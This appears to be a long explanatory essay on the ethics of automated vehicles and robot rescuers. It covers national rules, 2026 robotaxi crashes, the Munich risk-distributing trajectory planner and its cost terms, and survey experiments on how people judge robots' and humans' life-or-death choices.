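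In Germany a majority might not be able to change the rule, because the constitution forbids any amendment that affects the guarantee of human dignity. If that guarantee requires the ban on weighing age, Parliament cannot lift the ban. The 2006 ruling supports that reading but does not settle the question, because it concerned the state killing people to save others, not a car that was bound to hit somebody.

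### Rules in other places

The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, calls Germany a pioneer in legislation on automated driving. The European Union followed Germany's approach in its 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These rules also forbid weighing personal characteristics when a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, and they do not let the car prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside.

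Britain and the United Nations judge automated cars by comparison with human drivers. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems uses a similar benchmark. Such a standard can show that a car should have braked earlier, but it can't settle whether the car should hit a child or a pensioner, since careful drivers might do either.

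In 2025, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research on driving automation. They give priority to human life, as Germany's rule 7 does, but that priority doesn't determine which of two people to protect.

An expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group thought regulators might find it impossible to specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It would accept the car's behaviour in such a crash as ethical if that behaviour resulted from how the car distributes risk whenever it is driving, provided that this way of distributing risk makes the roads safer and treats different kinds of road user more equally.

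## A driving system that distributes risk

The expert group treats an unavoidable crash as one moment in a journey during which the car constantly distributes risk. When a car overtakes a cyclist, for example, leaving a wide gap is safer for the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. Some philosophers and engineers think these everyday choices matter more than the choice between hitting a child and hitting a pensioner, because a real car will hardly ever be able to determine that it must kill one of two people.

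### Whether cars face fatal choices

*Risk* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury it would cause. Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that designers should manage risk instead of choosing victims. The same year, Nyholm and Smids objected to the trolley comparison mainly because of uncertainty. De Freitas and colleagues argued in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) that trolley dilemmas are of limited use to engineers and regulators, who would learn more by testing whether a car drives sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

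A car usually has a choice of victims only when it is too close to stop but still far enough away to steer. Simple physics shows that this is rare in a city. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop if it brakes at a rate a, and v√(2s/a) to move sideways by a distance s at the same acceleration. In the table, a is 7.8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and s is two metres.

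| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 3.7 m | 5.4 m |
| 30 mph | 11.5 m | 9.6 m |
| 60 mph | 46 m | 19 m |

At 17 mph, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve. At about 25 mph, it needs the same distance to do either. At 60 mph, there is a 27-metre stretch where the car can steer around an obstacle but can't stop before hitting it. These figures are rough because real cars take time to respond and can brake while steering, but they suggest that a choice between victims is more likely on a fast road than on a city street.

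Keeling replied to the objection in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argued that simplified cases can still test principles, and illustrated this with a comparison to the ideal gas law. A designer who programs a car to minimise total risk has adopted a principle that implies a car certain to kill either one person or five should kill the one. Anyone who rejects that answer has a reason to doubt the principle, even if no car ever faces the case. So Keeling can accept that such cases are rare. Robotaxis now provide some evidence of how rare they are.

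### Robotaxi collisions in 2025 and 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the girl got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right side hit her, causing minor injuries.

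The car could not see the girl until she came out from behind the SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her immediately and had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. Neither account gives the time between detection and impact, but at the braking rate assumed above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 metres. The company's crash filing, included in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, puts the stopped vehicles on the robotaxi's left, and the girl was running to its right. The car had no time to swerve and no useful direction to swerve in, and braking did not endanger anyone else.

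Waymo estimates from a computer model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Even if that is right, the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that the crash happened at drop-off time with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

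The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Here the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is 225, so the same braking would have stopped a car traveling at 15 mph before it reached the girl. This is only an estimate, since a slower car would have reached that spot later. But it suggests that the car's most important decision was how fast to drive past a queue that might hide a child, which meant balancing children's safety against the time of Waymo's customers.

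In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after an SUV hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the side of a robotaxi. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the empty robotaxi was travelling at 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet ahead, stepping into the far side of the road. At that speed it would have covered the distance in 4.3 seconds, which gave it far more time than in Santa Monica. It slowed in case he crossed into its lane, and was moving at 5 mph when he struck it. Slowing was sensible, and there was no one else the car could have protected at his expense.

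Several other serious crashes also began with another driver. In early 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty robotaxi, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the road, then swerved into a robotaxi in the opposite lane, according to ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The same month, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a robotaxi that had already stopped. Waymo's filing on that crash appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

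A crash in Los Angeles in September 2026 came closest to Goodall's example of the oncoming bus. A fast-moving SUV crossed three lanes towards a robotaxi, which slowed down. The SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. According to the filing on The Machine Record, the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The robotaxi might instead have tried to steer out of the way, perhaps towards the pavement. The filing mentions no pedestrians there and doesn't include which other paths the car's software evaluated.

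The wider record is similar. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers 2,450 American crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2026 and compares those up to 2024 with crashes of human-driven vehicles. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it. For human-driven vehicles the two numbers are equal. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles, and a stationary car has no choice about whom to hit. The car was empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, so there was no passenger to weigh against people outside.

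This evidence supports the objection for city driving, but operators write the crash narratives themselves. Jang used a language model to determine from these narratives which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Under the stricter definition of "driverless", nearly all the driverless crashes in the comparison came from a single company. If a car swerves and frightens a cyclist but hits no one, there is usually no crash to report.

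### How the planner calculates risk

Goodall's formula compares crashes by adding up probability times severity for each path. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich extended this idea to all driving in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; final journal version 2023). They designed their planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next, to follow the European expert group's recommendations.

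The planner first generates many paths the car could take over the next few seconds. It calculates a risk for every road user on every path, sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable, and gives each of the best ones a penalty score. The car starts to follow the path with the lowest score, but the planner repeats the whole process after a single time step, so a cyclist who wobbles will change the car's plan.

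The system estimates the probability of a collision by using a neural network to predict where each road user will go. The network predicts a most likely path and a spread of less likely positions around it, and the planner uses these to calculate how likely the car is to overlap with the other person or vehicle. The researchers left out other kinds of uncertainty, such as mistakes in detecting people.

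The planner then estimates injury on a scale from 0 to 1. It first works out how abruptly each party's speed would change. If A and B collide, with masses m and speeds v, at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

For example, if a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second (22 mph), the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10 = 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second formula turns this change into an injury score:

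H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The score H represents the probability of a serious injury or worse. It rises with Δv and depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers set the constants using American crash data and used separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The score excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

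The planner multiplies the probability by H to get the risk at each moment. It then takes the highest value along the path as the risk of colliding with a given road user. Adding the values would count the same possible collision more than once. If a cyclist has a 1 per cent chance of being in the car's way at each of ten successive moments, that does not mean there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

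### The cap and the cost terms

A path is fully valid only if its risk is below the maximum acceptable risk. In the researchers' example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed this limit, so the car stays behind them. If there is a valid path, the planner chooses the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If there is no valid path, it chooses based on risk alone.

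The researchers did not set the limit. They suggest that the current safety of human drivers gives a first indication of what it should be, but that the public will expect automated cars to be considerably safer. A limit of zero would prevent the car from driving at all, so whoever sets the limit decides how much danger people outside the car must accept for passengers to travel.

The cost for risk combines four terms:

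J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk across all the road users the car has detected, so minimising it also minimises the total risk when the number of road users is fixed. J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, which discourages the car from concentrating risk on one of them. J_M is based on the worst injury anybody could suffer on that path, however unlikely. Each w is a weight, and a larger weight gives its term more influence.

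To account for fault through J_R, the planner subtracts part of the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, using a number r between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5 for a pedestrian who crosses illegally, the planner is meant to leave half of that pedestrian's risk out of the average. Because r can never reach 1, the car should always count some of the risk to a person at fault. But the subtraction works as intended only if the program also divides J_R by the number of road users, as it does for J_B, and the published formula omits that step.

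Road users who break a traffic rule bear some responsibility. Drivers of heavy vehicles also bear a little, however well they drive, because their vehicles endanger others. A driver who could run into the vehicle in front bears more than the driver ahead. But the planner can't always tell who deserves blame. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road, who may be careless or may be running for their life.

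Children present a similar problem. If the planner counted crossing between stopped cars as a violation, it would give less weight to the risk facing the girl in Santa Monica. Moral Machine users seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally. A planner that accounts for fault but ignores age cannot make that exception, so it protects children less than a rule that ignored both.

### A cyclist and a passenger

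Suppose a car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist. On path A, it passes slowly but close to the cyclist. On path B, it leaves more room but speeds up and moves nearer to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented estimates.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist (probability × injury) | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 |
| Risk to passenger (probability × injury) | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 |
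| Total risk | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.009 | 0 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Worst possible injury | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Minimising total risk slightly favours path A, while equalising risk and protecting the person at greatest risk both favour path B. A planner that used only J_B and J_E would choose path A only if w_B were more than 18 times w_E, because A is 0.0005 better on average risk but 0.009 worse on equality.

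The third term, J_M, complicates this because it depends on the worst injury rather than the highest risk. A collision on path B is less likely but would happen at a higher speed, so J_M favours path A. Injury scores are also much larger than risks, because a risk is an injury score multiplied by a small probability. To keep the injury scores from outweighing the risks, the researchers raise the worst injury score to a power γ of at least 1. A higher γ makes the score smaller.

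With all the weights at 1, nobody at fault and γ at 5, J_M is 0.5⁵ = 0.031 for path A and 0.6⁵ = 0.078 for path B. The total costs are then 0.046 and 0.084, so the car takes path A. Raising γ to 10 lowers J_M to 0.001 and 0.006 and the total costs to 0.015 and 0.012, so the car takes path B. The weights are the same in both cases, so a regulator who checked only the weights would miss a setting that determines whether the car favours the cyclist.

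The cap could also settle the choice. A limit of 0.008 rules out path A because of the risk to the cyclist. A limit of 0.005 rules out both paths, and the car would stay behind the cyclist if it could do so safely. A considerate driver might do the same and arrive half a minute later. The fatal dilemmas leave this option out, although it is often the best one in everyday driving.

### Results in simulation

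Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated situations on urban, rural and motorway roads. Some situations came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be especially dangerous. One planner gave the ethical principles equal weight, a "selfish" one minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one did not account for risk.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest in each group of road users. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. People in the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were reluctant to buy cars that would sacrifice them, but they might object less to a small increase in risk.

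Still, we would expect a planner designed to reduce a measure of risk to do well on that measure. The simulated accidents were a better test because they showed whether the predicted danger led to collisions. The ethical planner's advantage over the selfish one was much less clear for pedestrians and cyclists in this test. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents.

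The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Real cyclists move over, and pedestrians may step out more often once they learn that driverless cars always stop. Because nobody in the simulation could respond, the researchers left out the responsibility term. The results therefore don't show what happens when the car gives less weight to risks faced by people at fault.

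TUM planned to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Other engineers have since questioned whether one way of distributing risk can be fair from everyone's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk to the car and minimising risk to other road users, which would let researchers compare the results.

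### Weights taken from public choices

Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights should come from a social consensus. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues tried to measure what people want. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78 per cent of them students, and excluded two who failed checks for attention and consistency. Each participant saw 24 pairs of possible actions by a driverless car and chose one action or neither from each pair.

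The actions differed in six ways: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had lived, whether the car broke the law, and damage to the environment. The researchers never paired a minor injury with a death, because they expected everyone to avoid the death regardless of the other factors.

They used these choices to build an *Ethical Goal Function*, a two-stage formula that scores possible actions. First, if one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful action. If both actions are in the same category, the car adds up weights for each action's features and takes the action with the higher total. Unlike the AMCEs from the Moral Machine, these weights combine into a score that a car could use.

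The equation that Agrawal and colleagues used for Moral Machine choices also converts these totals into the predicted share of participants who would choose each action. In life-threatening cases, a serious injury had a weight of 0.455 and a death had a weight of −0.697. With everything else equal, the equation predicts that 76 per cent of participants would choose the serious injury over the death.

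Age can reverse this. Harming someone partway through life had a weight of −1.77, compared with 0 for someone who had lived a full life. An old person's death scores −0.697, while a serious injury to the younger person scores 0.455 − 1.77 = −1.315. Under this formula, the car would let the old person die. Some participants likewise said they would accept the death of someone over 80 to spare a child lifelong trauma. But many of the weights were strongly correlated, which makes individual values unreliable, and the researchers later removed or merged some features.

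The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of people's choices between two actions. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so the choices followed some pattern. The 63.8 per cent is an average over five rounds, which ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. In each round, the researchers fitted the model to most of the data and tested it on the rest.

Part of the problem was that the participants disagreed. Their answers scored 0.29 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. When two people make opposite choices in the same case, a formula with one set of weights cannot predict both. Gros and colleagues suggest fitting separate formulas to groups of like-minded people, but this leaves open which group's formula a car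 should use.

Participants were also uneasy about some of their own answers. All of them said a car should always consider physical harm, but only 10 per cent said it should always consider how much life a person had lived, even though age strongly affected their choices. Gros and colleagues see a gap between people's principles and their decisions, as Awad and colleagues did when Moral Machine users chose equal treatment for executives and homeless people on the sliders.

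The Munich planner handles probabilities, but its creators chose equal weights only as an example. The Ethical Goal Function's weights are based on evidence, but the participants chose between outcomes that were certain, so the realism objection applies to it almost as much as to the Moral Machine. Its weights don't show whether people would accept a slightly higher total risk to spare a cyclist most of the danger. A survey could test this with paths like A and B.

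### Age, body size and helmets

The Munich planner does not use age, so it is easier to reconcile with the German ban on weighing personal features. But ignoring age does not protect everybody equally. The injury formula reflects typical victims in the crash data, so the planner might give an impact a score of 0.5 for both a healthy young man and a frail old woman, when the true scores would be 0.3 for him and 0.8 for her. The planner would then have no basis for giving her extra room, although she needs it more.

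Age may also affect the car's decisions indirectly, through its predictions of how people will move. Children change direction suddenly, so a good prediction model will be less certain where a child will go. That can raise the estimated probability of a collision, and the car will slow down or move over. An old man who takes longer to cross the road may get more space for a similar reason. This influence seems fair when the car still has time to avoid everyone. It is harder to defend when the car must hit somebody, because the same estimates could then make it steer towards the person whose movements are easier to predict.

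Body size enters the formula through mass, but for pedestrians it makes little difference. If a 1,500 kg car hits someone at 10 metres per second, the person's speed changes by 9.7 metres per second if they weigh 50 kg and by 9.4 if they weigh 100 kg. A car can't weigh pedestrians anyway, so a designer could use the same standard mass for all of them.

A vehicle's mass matters much more. Suppose the same robotaxi is empty and must hit either a 1,000 kg hatchback or a 2,500 kg SUV, again at 10 metres per second. The hatchback's speed would change by 6 metres per second and the SUV's by 3.75, so minimising injury means hitting the SUV. With a passenger on board, the choice is less clear, because hitting the SUV would change the robotaxi's speed by 6.25 metres per second instead of 4.

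Lin described a similar problem with motorcyclists. If a car must hit one of two riders and only one is wearing a helmet, minimising injury means hitting the rider with the helmet. That rider suffers for taking a sensible precaution. The same problem arises with cyclists.

Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and the injury score would be 0.4 for the one with a helmet and 0.6 for the one without. A car that always minimises injury hits the cyclist with the helmet, whose expected injury is therefore 0.4. If that cyclist took the helmet off, both would have a score of 0.6. With an even chance of being hit, the cyclist's expected injury would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So in this kind of crash, the cyclist would be safer without a helmet. Few people would stop wearing one for this reason, because such crashes are very rare and helmets help in all the others. But the rule is unfair to cyclists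 who wear helmets even if nobody changes their behaviour.

The Munich planner avoids the problem because its injury formula does not include helmets, so it treats the two cyclists alike if they are moving in the same way. If engineers added helmets to make the injury estimates more accurate, the planner would favour hitting the cyclist with the helmet, however its three terms were weighted. Hitting that cyclist gives a lower average risk, a smaller difference between the two risks and a less severe worst injury.

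Engineers could instead consider whether cyclists are wearing helmets when estimating danger in ordinary driving, but ignore helmets when the car has to hit someone. The car would then leave more room for a cyclist without a helmet as long as this didn't put anyone else in more danger. But the Munich planner has no separate mode for dilemmas. It uses the same estimates throughout, and moving slightly away from one cyclist may bring the car closer to another.

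A heavy SUV protects its driver much as a helmet protects a cyclist, but the SUV's extra weight also increases the damage to whatever it hits, while the helmet endangers nobody else. This gives the planner's designers a reason to assign some responsibility to the SUV's driver and none to the cyclist for wearing a helmet.

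## Rescue robots and victims who caused the accident

The Munich planner can give less weight to people who caused the danger, but somebody has to decide how much less. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge fault when a lifeguard cannot save everyone. In their scenario, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. The lifeguard, who is a human in some versions and a robot in others, has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters.

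This is a scarcity dilemma with fatal stakes. As in the case of the five who dropped the drug, the lifeguard should save the larger group, the two drunk motorboaters, if fault only breaks ties, but the innocent fisherman if careless people forfeit their claims. On a view in between, each motorboater counts for some fraction of an innocent person, and the lifeguard should save the fisherman if that fraction is less than half.

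### Why the lifeguard cannot do nothing

In the usual trolley case, the only way to avoid killing one person is to do nothing and let several die. Someone who condemns a robot for letting them die may care about the number of deaths, or may dislike a robot that stands idle in an emergency. People also tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, and they may be more lenient about a human's failure to act than a robot's.

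Sundvall and colleagues therefore made the lifeguard choose between two rescues, with no option of doing nothing. The lifeguard also decides without orders, so nobody can shift the responsibility to a superior. The results can show how people weigh innocence against numbers in a rescue, but not whether they would want a robot to kill a guilty person to protect an innocent one, because the lifeguard injures nobody.

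Seven of the eight studies were randomised experiments, with 3,752 participants in total. The other was a Finnish web survey that about 19,000 people answered.

### One innocent person or two drunk ones

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read about one lifeguard making one choice and rated their approval of it from 1 to 7. When the lifeguard was a robot, average approval was 1.01 points higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the gap was 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance.

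Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap was 0.60 for the robot and 0.17 for the human.

Two experiments at a library in Helsinki, with 186 and 266 participants, tested whether the kind of robot mattered. The first compared a human with an android that could think for itself and a floating drone that only followed its program. Participants approved less of saving the motorboaters when the android did it than when the human or the drone did (d = 0.37). In the second, the drone could think for itself and the android could not. Participants preferred that each robot save the fisherman, by 1.36 points for the android and 0.99 for the drone, while the gap for the human was again too small to rule out chance. Either a human-like body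 or a human-like mind may be enough to make people stricter, although only about 30 to 45 people judged each combination.

The next experiment, with 446 English speakers, had only one motorboater, so the numbers were equal. Participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman and judged the human and robot rescuers alike. The researchers also varied the motorboater's social status, in case people had been siding with a poor fisherman against rich boat owners. Approval for saving the fisherman was 0.43 points higher when the motorboater had high rather than low status (d = 0.26). High status therefore counted slightly against the person at fault, whereas Moral Machine users had favoured executives over homeless people.

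The web survey ran on the site of Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, from April 2020. Visitors rated how acceptable it would be for a robot to make each rescue, first with drunk motorboaters and then with sober ones whose motor had failed. The table groups ratings of 1 to 3 as unacceptable and 5 to 7 as acceptable.

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Average rating |
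|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | Fisherman | 6.1% | 89.1% | 6.32 |
| Drunk motorboaters | Two motorboaters | 67.0% | 23.2% | 2.94 |
| Motor failure | Fisherman | 22.4% | 55.6% | 4.93 |
| Motor failure | Two motorboaters | 17.7% | 62.4% | 5.10 |

Ratings of the two rescues differed greatly when the motorboaters were drunk (d = 1.89) but hardly at all when nobody was at fault (d = 0.09). Saving two innocent people rated barely higher than saving one, which is surprising because Moral Machine users strongly preferred to save larger groups. One reason may be that the Finnish respondents rated each rescue separately and could approve of both. After the motor failure, more than a third gave the top rating to saving the fisherman, and slightly more gave it to saving the motorboaters. Someone who agrees with Taurek that either rescue is permissible could give both rescues the top rating,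 but so could someone who would save the two if they had to choose.

The fixed order may also have affected the answers, since respondents had just favoured the fisherman in the drunk version. Like the Moral Machine's users, they were volunteers. The survey did not ask about a human lifeguard, so it is unclear whether the preference for innocent victims was specific to robots.

### When all the victims are equally innocent or guilty

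The remaining experiments varied who was drunk, and each participant rated both rescues. In one experiment with 912 English speakers and another with 811 Czechs, either the fisherman or the motorboaters had caused the crash. Participants rated saving the guilty side as less acceptable, by an average of 2.32 points among the English speakers and 1.63 among the Czechs.

If the fisherman is drunk, saving him means leaving two innocent people to drown. Participants found this choice less acceptable from a robot than from a human, by 0.69 points in the English-speaking sample and 0.76 in the Czech one (d = 0.25 and 0.26). If the motorboaters are drunk, saving them still saves more lives. The Czechs rated the robot 0.40 points lower than the human for this choice, but the English speakers rated the two almost the same. The first Finnish experiment had found that people object to this choice more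 when a robot makes it, but that difference did not appear in the larger English-speaking sample.

In the last experiment, 915 English speakers read either that both parties were drunk or that both were steering responsibly when strong waves threw their boats together. Participants clearly preferred saving two people to saving one, whether all three were innocent or all three were guilty. They rated a robot that saved only the fisherman 0.49 points lower than a human who did the same (d = 0.26), but rated the robot and the human about equally for saving the other two. Because these participants had not first answered a question about drunk motorboaters, the result suggests that the web survey understated how much people care about the number of people saved.

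Participants objected slightly more to a robot that saved one innocent person and left two innocent people to die than to a robot that saved one drunk person and left two others. The researchers had expected the second robot to receive the lowest ratings.

These answers also help show whether people wanted to protect the innocent or punish the guilty. Participants preferred to save the two motorboaters over the fisherman, whereas someone who wanted to punish as many drunk people as possible would have let the two drown. Sundvall and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that people mainly wanted to protect the innocent. It also suggests that participants did not think drunk people had lost all claim to rescue. They gave drunk people lower priority than an innocent person, but when choosing among drunk people, they still preferred to save the larger number.

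How much lower is unclear, because the researchers never tested more than two people against one. If a drunk motorboater counts for a third of an innocent person, the lifeguard should save the fisherman rather than two motorboaters, but should save four motorboaters rather than the fisherman. Giving innocent people absolute priority would therefore go well beyond the evidence. The motorboaters are also unusually clearly at fault, because they were drunk and caused the crash. A jaywalker may have broken a rule without endangering anyone else. A robot at sea also could not easily tell who had been drinking.

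When the researchers combined their experiments, people approved slightly less of robots' decisions than of identical human ones, with an effect of 0.17 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. The effect was 0.29 for saving the guilty and 0.06 for saving the innocent, and the latter was not statistically significant. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 would mean that a random person judging the robot gave a lower rating than a random person judging the human about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

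Fault itself had a much larger effect, of 1.46 for robots and 1.15 for humans. The difference between the two was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another that made different assumptions. So people clearly prefer that both robot and human lifeguards save the innocent, but the evidence that they insist on it more for robots is weaker.

### Robots that let four people die

An earlier and better-known result seems to contradict this one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering, and they will die when it hits a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can divert the train on to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants thought diverting the train was more permissible for the robot than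 for the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting it than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for both.

Both results can hold because people have different things to consider in the two cases. None of the miners is at fault, so respondents can consider only the numbers and whether killing is acceptable. The boat case involves fault but no killing, and the choice is between two lives and one instead of four and one. When Sundvall and colleagues made fault equal, their participants also objected more when a robot saved the smaller number than when a human did. On this account, people judge robots more severely than humans for violating whichever moral standard stands out in the case. Sundvall and colleagues are more cautious, because the two cases differ in several ways and no experiment has varied those differences one at a time.

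This account still does not explain why Malle's participants were more lenient towards a robot that killed the one miner, but that finding has not held up well. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), Malle and his co-authors reported thirteen studies in 2025 in which people applied similar norms to humans and robots in such dilemmas, except mainly that they blamed humans less for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, found that both Americans and Japanese judged robots more harshly than humans for inaction.

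The most reliable difference between how people judge robots and humans in the train case concerns inaction, the option that Sundvall and colleagues removed. People can imagine freezing at the switch or being unable to kill a stranger, so they may forgive a repairman who does nothing, whereas a robot that does nothing seems to have failed at its job.

The robot's appearance also matters, but the results conflict. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found that people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, but tended to judge a humanoid robot as they judged a human. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) likewise found that people judge machines more as they judge humans when they think the machines are better able to plan and act. Yet in the first library experiment, the thinking android was the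 robot that participants judged most differently from the human. Unease about robots that look almost human may be part of the reason. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants condemned a decision to sacrifice one person for several others more strongly when a creepy robot made it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did.

### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

A real repair robot would divert the train only because its engineers had designed it to, but most of these experiments did not mention engineers. In August 2025, Chen and Xie put the mine-train case to 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant judged one of four agents: a repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves. Participants said whether diverting the train,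 or programming the robot to divert it, was permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

| Agent | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the plain robot received the same verdict on permissibility, and the 5.6-percentage-point difference in judgments of what they should do was not statistically significant. This result matches the thirteen later studies by Malle and his co-authors better than it matches the original study.

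Support fell when the description mentioned the engineers. Fewer people thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than thought the plain robot should divert it. This gap of 13.4 points is the clearest result, because with about 250 people judging each agent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight points. The gap between the engineers and the repairman was about eight points on both questions, which is borderline. Nearly two-thirds of participants still wanted the engineers to program the robot to save the four.

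Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. The first is that programming a robot turns one tragic choice into a standing rule, and people may object to the rule more than to the single act. This resembles Jaques's point that an algorithm is a policy. The second is that mentioning the engineers may remind people that somebody chose to give the decision to a machine. Of the participants who judged the programmed robot, 12.4 per cent wrote that they mainly objected to a robot making such a decision at all, compared with 7.6 per cent of those who judged the plain robot. A language model sorted these written responses, so the percentages are tentative.

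To help separate the two explanations, a further version of the experiment could have the company order its human repairmen always to divert a train towards the smaller number of people. If support fell as much as it did for the engineers, the standing rule would be the likely cause, since no machine would be involved. The description of the engineers was also vague. People may hold an engineer more responsible for writing an explicit instruction to kill one miner than for training a robot on examples that lead it to do so.

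Some participants also did not treat "permissible" and "should" as meaning the same thing. Of the 333 who called it impermissible to divert the train, 89 still said the agent should do it. They may have thought that killing the miner was wrong but letting four die was worse. The main results of the boat experiments are ratings of how acceptable or wrong each rescue was, so some participants who rated a rescue as wrong may still have wanted the lifeguard to carry it out.

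### When people judge humans and machines alike

Blame can differ even when people agree about what an agent should do. Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) presented four life-or-death dilemmas to 491 people online and four dilemmas with serious but non-fatal consequences to another 490. Participants judged humans and machines that had either acted or done nothing. They rated the same choices about equally appropriate for both, but on average they blamed the humans more and also trusted them more. Perhaps people think blame requires a mind that could have known better, and trust machines less for the same reason.

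Participants assigned more blame in the fatal dilemmas than in the non-fatal ones, but the stakes made no difference to trust. Whether participants agreed with the choice affected both blame and trust by far the most, regardless of who had made it. In the boat experiments, fault had similarly mattered more than the type of lifeguard.

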